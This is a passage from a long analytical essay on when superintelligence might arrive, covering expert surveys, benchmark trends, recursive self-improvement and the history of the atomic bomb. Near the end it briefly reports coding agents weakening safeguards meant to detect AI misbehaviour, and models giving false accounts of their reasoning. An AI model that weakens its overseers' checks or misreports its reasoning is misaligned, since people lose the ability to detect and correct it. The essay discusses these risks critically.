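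The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. A respondent who expected AGI to come from language models plus a few years of improvements could have answered "unlikely", because that path involves more than scaling up. The question was also about AGI rather than superintelligence, and it didn't cover whether the builders would have to understand what they made.

The research project AI Impacts runs larger surveys of people who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it asked 2,778 of them when unaided machines would be able to outperform humans at every task, and the median answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the median was 2116. The second date is 69 years later than the first, but it shouldn't be later at all, because an occupation is made up of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every occupation.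 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes another inconsistency in the same survey: respondents gave machines a 25% chance of being able to do everything by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

The respondents know a lot about AI, but they probably hadn't thought much about dates before being asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. It also warns that researchers optimistic about the field may be more likely to take part in surveys. AI Impacts checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates, so the inconsistent answers seem a more serious problem.

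AI Impacts has since published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but collected the answers in 2024. The best source for more recent views is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey counted a commercial system as AGI only if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

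Someone who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%, and a 50% chance only by around 2057.

### Extrapolating from computation and benchmarks

Other forecasters use compute-based models, such as Cotra's, to calculate a date. They estimate how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system, then project when somebody will be able to afford it. Suppose a company uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations now, its computation grows fourfold a year, and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful every year. Its effective computation then grows twelvefold a year. If training the system would take 10<sup>30</sup> operations with today's algorithms, the company gets there in 3.7 years, and if it would take 10<sup>36</sup>, in 9.3 years. Nobody knows the required amount to within a factor of a million, and no company can quadruple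 its computation every year for long. These models also assume that enough computation will produce a sufficiently capable system, which the sceptics deny.

Extrapolating from benchmarks avoids guessing how much computation a mind needs. The most popular measure is METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete with a given success rate. In April 2026 the leading model had a horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success.

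If the horizon doubles every 5.5 months, and a company can do without human programmers once a model handles three-year tasks (about 6,000 working hours), the 12 more doublings needed would finish in late 2031. If the horizon doubles every four months and one-year tasks are enough, the date is late 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made both changes in early 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median for when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His dates are earlier than these calculations suggest, partly because his model lets growth speed up. He shortened the doubling time because of new measurements, but he cut the required task length because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. So part of the shift came from judgement, which a reader who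 saw only the trend line might not notice.

Most forecasts of the past two years have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with results, including those he made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. He had been more optimistic than most of that panel on the first two rows below.

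| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached by spring 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

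The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were the furthest off. AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and things they expected within six months typically took six to 18. Todd thinks people erred partly because they counted percentage points instead of doublings. A rise from 2% to 4% looks like almost nothing, but it doubles the score, and two more doublings take it to 16%.

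Forecasters did correctly predict that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. Benchmark results have been a good guide to later benchmark results, but a much poorer guide to economic effects.

### What might be missing

Newport thinks that superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is "many, many key technical innovations away", and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He adds that AI is more than language models, since the systems that drive cars and predict the shapes of proteins have little to do with them. His essay asserts that innovations are missing without saying which, but other sceptics name the ones they think are missing.

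Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2025 that people would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) (Fortune, 2025). His main reason is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. LeCun thinks it is possible to learn from what a child sees because most of it is repetitive, though one could object that the repetition weakens his comparison. He wants systems that learn from video to predict the consequences of actions, and that use those predictions to plan.

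Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is a more surprising sceptic, because enthusiasts for scaling have long quoted his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In it he argued that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. But in 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models were a dead end. They learn to imitate what people write, whereas an animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts throughout its life. In Sutton's view, language models rely on human knowledge, so the argument of his essay counts against them.

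The AAAI report made similar criticisms. According to The Decoder, it said current systems struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously and had no structured memory of past events.

Byrnes thinks the missing idea is a learning algorithm like the brain's. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*, he predicts that once somebody finds it, turning it from a curiosity into superintelligence will take surprisingly little further research and computing power. People who think an idea is missing often find that reassuring, but it should reassure them only until the idea is found. If Byrnes is right, today's companies won't accidentally create superintelligence by training larger language models, but a small group working on something that looks unimportant might build a system far more capable than it intended. That makes his view the most worrying of these for anyone concerned about accidents.

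### The case for present methods

The leading companies are much more confident. In early 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, added that the leading laboratories were "very close" to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

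None of this means that scale alone will be enough. If AI systems do the research, they might discover whatever is missing. The companies would then be right that superintelligence is coming, even if the sceptics are right that today's models lack something essential. Newport dismisses this hope as a decades-old trope that lets people avoid the technical details.

The best reason to take the companies seriously is that language models have repeatedly gained abilities without the new ideas that experts thought they needed. For example, PaLM could compare word meanings without the redesign that GPT-3's developers had suggested. The argument that language models will never do something is therefore weak unless there is a reason to think that case is different.

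Both sides have something to gain. The companies need investors to pay for enormous data centres, and LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company based on his alternative.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, takes a view between the two. In November 2025 he told Patel that the field had been in an age of scaling from about 2020 to 2025 and was returning to an age of research, this time with very large computers. He expected present methods to keep improving for a while and then level off. He thinks they lack people's ability to generalise from a little experience. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, though he thinks the models are a more extreme case. Most people would expect a better career for a student who does nearly as well after only 100 hours of practice.

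Language models get far more practice than people do. Someone who hears 30,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 220 million words. Trinity Large's 17 trillion training tokens are more than 50,000 times as much text, even though a token is usually shorter than a word. Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person within five to 20 years, so he thought the missing idea was important but not especially far off.

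### A few large insights or many small ones?

How suddenly superintelligence could arrive depends on how big the missing ideas are. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights about how minds work might let a small project pull far ahead of everyone else, perhaps within weeks. Hanson thought a capable mind needs a huge number of separate tools and facts, which many organisations would supply gradually and trade with one another.

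Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are only three or four times as large and have much the same layout, so a few changes seem to have had an enormous effect. Hanson replied that our ancestors' great advantage was culture. Once people could copy one another well, useful knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations, and a lone human without it isn't especially capable. He also argued from the history of innovation, in which most gains usually come from many small improvements.

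In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go solely by playing against itself, and in three days it surpassed the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his view, since one fairly simple design had replaced centuries of human knowledge about the game. Hanson answered that Go was one narrow task, and that a simple design might do well at it without doing well at everything.

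Language models partly support both Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's. The same architecture and training procedure can produce a model that translates, writes programs and proves theorems, without programmers building a separate module for each task, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But the models need an enormous amount of human knowledge, and several competing companies have improved them step by step, as Hanson would have predicted.

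Hanson's view did worse on timing. Around 2012 he began asking AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. They typically said 5–10%. At that pace, reaching human level would take two to four centuries, which is hard to believe now. But this doesn't refute his claim about small insights, because they can arrive very quickly when enough people are looking for them.

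### The evidence from 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. Two months earlier, OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026).

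Both are among the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024, their median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave it only a 30% chance of happening by 2040. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people to predict such rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

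These proofs are strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what people have already written. They are weaker evidence against LeCun's or Newport's views, because a system can be brilliant at mathematics and poor at other things. Mukunda argues that AI has advanced most in fields with plenty of data, rapid feedback and clear right answers. A computer can reject a faulty proof quickly, but a cancer researcher may wait years to learn whether a treatment works.

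The AAAI survey also found that some 62% of those who answered thought human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic of the kind programmers write by hand. They could cite the proofs as support, since Lean is a symbolic system, but Lean mainly checked the proof, and somebody or something still had to find it. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

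ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly whether models can handle unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 as a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player must work out. Humans could solve all of them, but the leading models at launch scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

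This counts against forecasts that models of this general kind would remain unable to handle new situations until someone found a very different design. It only partly answers Sutton, since learning the rules of a small game is much easier than learning a job over several months. Developers also knew what sort of test to prepare for. Changing the setup raised Astra's score by 30 percentage points, so some apparent limits of a model may be limits of the software around it.

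Epoch AI's results, by contrast, suggest that present methods may not suffice. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the group's standard for its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

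One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and many human applicants might also fail to meet its standard. Still, the results count against the view that today's models are already close to beating the best people at almost everything. They also give reason to doubt extrapolations from benchmarks, because Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's own benchmark index. These results are much like what we would expect from Sutskever's over-practised student.

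Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computation to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time. Public estimates of the computation used had typically been too high.

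If Kaplan is right, forecasters who track only computation have been measuring the smaller part of the progress. His account also weakens the objection that scaling won't be enough, because the companies have been finding new ideas all along as well as scaling. We can't tell from his claim whether those ideas were large or small, or whether the next ones will be as easy to find. But it suggests that this section's title poses a false choice, because today's methods may well be insufficient as they are, and the people using them have always kept changing them.

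On balance, the 2026 evidence seems to favour steady refinement over both pure scaling and a wholly new design. The support is only moderate because benchmarks are worst at measuring the abilities sceptics care about most, such as learning continuously on the job.

### Why Patel and Erdil disagree about dates

Some people have changed their minds a great deal this year. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Patel has also changed his mind, though by less. In 2025 he thought that models' inability to learn on the job would hold them back for years, and earlier in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best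 experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason.

The researcher Ege Erdil is less impressed. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The two disagree somewhat less than the dates suggest, since an AI could outperform every expert years before machines did all human work.

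The disagreement is mostly about how far success in mathematics will spread to other fields. Patel expects similar success in AI research. Erdil argued in 2025 that progress depends on more than intelligence, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments, or of real-world data, could hold back even very clever systems.

AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and medicine in this respect. A researcher can test many ideas on a small network within hours, which is nearly as convenient as having Lean check a proof. But some improvements that work on small networks fail on large ones, and finding that out can take a training run of several months. Kaplan's article gives Erdil some support, because it also calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Erdil's dates look more reasonable than Patel's if most of the useful ideas need large experiments, and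 less reasonable if small ones are enough.

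## What changes if AI systems do the research

OpenAI and Anthropic are already handing parts of AI research to their own models. If this goes far enough, people could deliberately build a superintelligence without discovering how intelligence works themselves, because the AI systems they built first would make the remaining discoveries. In this process, usually called recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, and each generation is better at improving the next.

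### Good's argument

The classic version of the idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on breaking codes in the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
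3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 is nearly as sound as it looks. A machine that surpasses any one designer could still be worse than the thousands of people who now work together to design AI systems, but its owners could presumably run many copies of it.

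Step 4 needs two assumptions that Good doesn't supply. The first is that each improvement helps enough with the next to make up for the next being harder to find. The second is that progress depends mainly on intelligence rather than on waiting for experimental results. Either assumption could be false, so Good's "unquestionably" is too strong.

The argument also begins with a machine that is already superintelligent, so it doesn't explain how people would get the first one. Good expected an intelligence explosion, but he thought people would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. The modern version of the argument starts earlier, with AI systems that do part of today's researchers' work and help to find whatever is missing.

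### When progress speeds up and when it fades

A simple model makes the first assumption easier to examine. Suppose that doubling the capability of a company's AI makes its research *s* times as fast. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each doubling also takes *h* times as much work as the one before. If the first doubling takes a time *T*, then

time for the *n*th doubling = *T* × (*h*/*s*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

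Progress accelerates if *s* is larger than *h* and slows if *s* is smaller. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and that *h* is 1.5.

| Research speed-up per doubling (*s*) | Months for the first four doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | 3.8 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 | 33 years |

Ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand, so a modest difference in *s* can determine whether capability explodes or climbs slowly. In the top row, the total time never exceeds four years, however many doublings follow. Real capability can't become infinite in four years, so something the model leaves out would have to slow the growth.

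One thing it leaves out is the work that AI can't speed up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's account of its progress towards recursive self-improvement, cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. Suppose AI does 90% of the research and people do the rest at their usual speed. If the AI becomes *x* times as fast, then

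overall research speed = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/*x*).

This cannot exceed 10, however large *x* becomes. If *x* doubles whenever capability does, and *h* is still 1.5, the first six doublings take 12, 9.9, 8.8, 8.6, 9.5 and 11.7 months. Progress accelerates for about three years and then slows. After five years capability is 64 times its starting level, compared with 32 times if it had doubled every year.

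AI might also take over the last 10%, and progress could then keep accelerating. But nobody knows *s* or *h* well enough to say which of these cases is closest to the truth.

### How much research AI already does

AI companies are deliberately trying to automate research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) set out the aim of building an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, and reported strong progress towards having one by March 2028. OpenAI said it had already built a "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

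OpenAI published newer figures in a November report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks with no human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

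The rate also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

The 46% figure covers only tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to hand over to AI, so it does not measure how much of the company's research AI now does. The researchers may also have become better at choosing suitable tasks. In September, OpenAI said that high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

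The reports contain less evidence about whether people or AI systems come up with the ideas. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews in which OpenAI's researchers said the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra came from people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pre-training. This kind of contribution matters most if AI is to find missing principles, though "helped" could mean a large contribution or a very small one.

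Anthropic has reported similar changes, with Claude writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's own software by May 2026. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against expecting such gains in real training, because they depend on how much room for improvement the original program leaves.

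In a more open-ended test, Anthropic asked Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computation. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and how to score it, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

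None of this measures whether research as a whole is faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer, because METR saw confidential evidence from inside the company. According to The Rundown AI, METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. But the assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

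Even if the estimate is right, we can't tell from it which row of the growth table we are in. A company whose research runs 1.9 times as fast could be at the start of an explosion or near the peak of a temporary burst.

### Can AI choose the right experiments?

Researchers often call the ability to choose good problems and experiments "research taste". It is hard to test separately from programming, because bad code can make a good idea fail. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two by having the model under test design the experiments and interpret the results, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. The eight tasks included choosing training data and making a model resist malicious prompts, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip.

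They also recruited 24 human experts to work with the same coding agent under the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If the best human needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a given score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

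Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into an existing forecasting model, in what they call a naive substitution. The model's probability that better experiment choice alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. In the simple model above, the higher probability means *s* is more likely to exceed *h*.

The models' final scores, ignoring how much computation they had used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. So models were rapidly learning to reach good results with less computation, but their best results were improving at much the same pace as before. Someone looking for an undiscovered principle probably needs better results more than savings in computation.

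Models also seem worse at judging research when no experiment can quickly settle the matter. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experienced researchers had already judged. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar weakness in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

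Anthropic's own test also suggests that models can often improve on a researcher's poor decisions, but seldom on good ones. Anthropic identified 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good decision, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

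Anthropic has two replies. The first is that research taste may be one more ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as it did the ability to explain jokes. The second is that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well. The second reply is better supported, since it only requires people to keep choosing the direction while AI does most of the rest. But human judgement then becomes the slow 10% in the example above, which limits how much research can speed up.

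### Limits of computation and time

Even perfect judgement might not help much if researchers spend most of their time waiting. Suppose a company needs 30 days to design a new model and 90 days to train it. If AI cut the design time to nothing, the cycle would shrink from 120 days to 90, and the company would work only a third faster. OpenAI expects computation to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

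AI could partly overcome this limit by making some training runs unnecessary. A company that used to train two large models to find one improvement would find improvements twice as fast if it could tell beforehand which model to train. The TasteVal results support this for small experiments. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick feedback, which large training runs don't give.

AI can also make existing chips do more, as in Anthropic's test of training speed. These gains must run out eventually, because every program needs some minimum amount of computation. Adding more chips is also slow, since new factories take years to build. These limits make an intelligence explosion within days hard to believe. They are much weaker evidence against a large acceleration over several years, which would still be very fast for most technologies.

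### What if the missing idea is out of reach?

Newport has some reason to dismiss the hope that AI will supply the missing ideas, because the argument for it can easily be circular. Suppose AI can't do great research because it can't learn continuously, as a person does over years of work on a problem. If it takes great research to discover how to build continuous learning, AI can't make that discovery.

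AI may be able to help find the ideas needed for superintelligence without finding them alone. People have found important ideas about learning without being superintelligent, and they may find the next one sooner if AI does their programming and runs their experiments. A sceptic could therefore be right about what is missing but wrong about how long it will take to find. For example, if the missing ideas are 40 years away at the present speed, and AI did half of the work ten times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the wait would fall to 22 years.

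How much AI helps also depends on where new ideas come from. More experiments should produce more ideas if researchers usually find them by noticing odd results, but might make little difference if an idea needs years of thought by someone with an unusual view of the problem. Anthropic says that today's training methods and architectures may never produce the judgement that great research requires, in which case progress could stall until somebody has a new idea. It considers this unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving, but a missing ability could easily be one nobody has learned to measure.

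The prospect of automated research is a reason to expect the missing ideas for superintelligence sooner if people or present AI systems could find them, but it is not evidence that they could.

### Would it be an accident?

A superintelligence that came from a deliberate programme of automated research would not be entirely accidental, but it could still go far beyond what the companies involved say they want. OpenAI wants an automated researcher that people supervise, and says that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome it should pursue. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes the industry will slow down. Anthropic's Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight."

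This would probably happen over several generations of models, with people approving each one. The danger is that their approval would become a weaker check. Anthropic has found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and an automated reviewer now also reads every proposed change. AI systems may also weaken the checks. EconoTimes mentions an OpenAI incident report in which two coding agents weakened safeguards meant to detect bad behaviour by AI.

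Automated research also complicates the claim that superintelligence must be engineered from known principles, because the claim doesn't specify who has to know them. An AI system might work out an explanatory theory of intelligence and use it to design its successor. The claim would then be true, but the people who owned the system still wouldn't understand the result.

A very long proof can be checked without anyone understanding it. Claude's original 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take about eight years to read at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day. A computer has checked the proof, so mathematicians can now rely on the theorem, but they can't tell from the check which steps contain the important ideas or whether those ideas would solve other problems. To learn that, somebody has to study the proof, shorten it and explain it.

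Mathematicians have some experience with proofs that show a result is true without showing why. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check far more cases than was practical by hand. Most mathematicians came to accept the result, but many complained that they still didn't see why it was true.

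Checking an AI design is much harder than checking a formal proof. Lean can establish that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but no program can establish that a new training method will always produce a model that behaves well. Researchers can only test the model, and they learn even less about why it works from a good score than they learn about why a theorem is true from a checked proof. Even in mathematics, checking is a burden when results arrive quickly. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a large batch of AI-generated results on 6 October 2026, withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

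People could ask the AI researcher to explain its design. This might work very well, since a system that can discover a theory may also be good at teaching it. But models sometimes give false accounts of how they reached an answer, so people would need a way to check the explanation. They could use the explanation to predict the results of new experiments. If those predictions kept coming true, people would have learned some of the theory. A company racing its competitors might not take the time to do this, because it could train and sell the new model without knowing why the design worked.

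## What was known before the atomic bomb was built

People who think that superintelligence must be engineered often point to the atomic bomb, which nobody could have built without knowing about nuclear fission. The example mostly holds up, because physicists could explain how a bomb would work more than five years before anyone built one. But they discovered the principles one at a time between 1933 and 1940, and some of their most important numbers were badly wrong.

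### From "moonshine" to fission

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists that hopes of getting useful energy from atoms were "moonshine", as the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported. He had good reasons to doubt it, because physicists were splitting atoms by firing protons and other positively charged particles at them, and the nucleus, which is also positively charged, repels such particles. About one in a million scored a direct hit, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Albert Einstein compared the method to shooting at birds in the dark in a place with few birds.

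The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was thinking about Rutherford's remark as he walked through London that autumn. It occurred to him that neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a single neutron could lead to two, then four, then eight. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and had the patent office keep it secret.

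Szilard didn't know of any element that would do this. One reaction he suggested, in beryllium, would have used more energy than it released, and others relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had shown to exist. So he had one of the bomb's central principles but no way to apply it, and an expert could reasonably have dismissed his patent in 1934.

In 1934, Enrico Fermi's team in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and split some of the nuclei without realising it. They thought they had made new elements heavier than uranium. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the chemist Ida Noddack suggested the same year that the nuclei might be breaking up, but she offered no proof and had little influence. Fermi received a Nobel Prize in 1938, partly for the supposed discovery of the new elements.

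For about four years, physicists caused fission without seeking or understanding it. Their experiments could not have set off a nuclear explosion, because a small sample of ordinary uranium loses or absorbs nearly all the neutrons that fission releases.

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium atom is little more than half as heavy as a uranium atom, so its presence was hard to explain. Hahn described the result to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled Nazi Germany. Over the Christmas holidays, she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Frisch soon set up the first experiment designed to demonstrate fission, as Reed (2025) recounts in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*.

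Once physicists knew about fission, a chain reaction was an easy idea. Ord reports that Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer thought of it independently, all within about a week. They still didn't know whether it would work. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and told a colleague who asked that he meant 10%, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team published measurements suggesting that fission released enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going.

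### The multiplication factor

Whether a chain reaction grows depends on the multiplication factor, *k*, which is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. When a nucleus of uranium-235 splits, it releases about 2.5 neutrons on average. Some of these escape through the surface of the uranium, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. If 40% of the neutrons cause another fission, then

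*k* = 2.5 × 0.4 = 1,

and the reaction continues at a steady rate. It grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if *k* is below 1.

The reaction doubles every ln 2 / ln *k* generations. If *k* is 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations. If *k* is 2, the reaction doubles every generation, and a single fission leads to 2<sup>80</sup>, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, fissions after 80 generations. That many atoms of uranium-235 weigh roughly half a kilogram, and splitting them releases about as much energy as 9,000 tons of TNT.

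In solid uranium-235 a generation lasts roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 80 take less than a millionth of a second. Half the energy comes from the last generation and 99.9% from the last ten. If the heat pushes the uranium apart ten generations too early, the explosion is only about a thousandth as strong. (In a real bomb *k* is below 2, and it falls as the metal expands.) Bomb designers therefore have to get *k* well above 1 before the reaction starts and keep the material together until the reaction has nearly finished.

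### The estimate of 1940

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting, and 0.7% uranium-235. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones do, so several physicists tried mixing uranium with water to slow the neutrons down.

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Nazism working at the University of Birmingham, explained why a chain reaction using slowed neutrons could never make a powerful bomb. In *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, written for the British government, they calculated that a slowed neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to hit a uranium nucleus. At that pace, heat would burst the container after the reaction had released about as much energy as an ordinary explosive. They proposed using nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons instead. According to Ord, the American programme overlooked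 this idea for two years, until the British passed it on, and the German programme seems never to have considered it.

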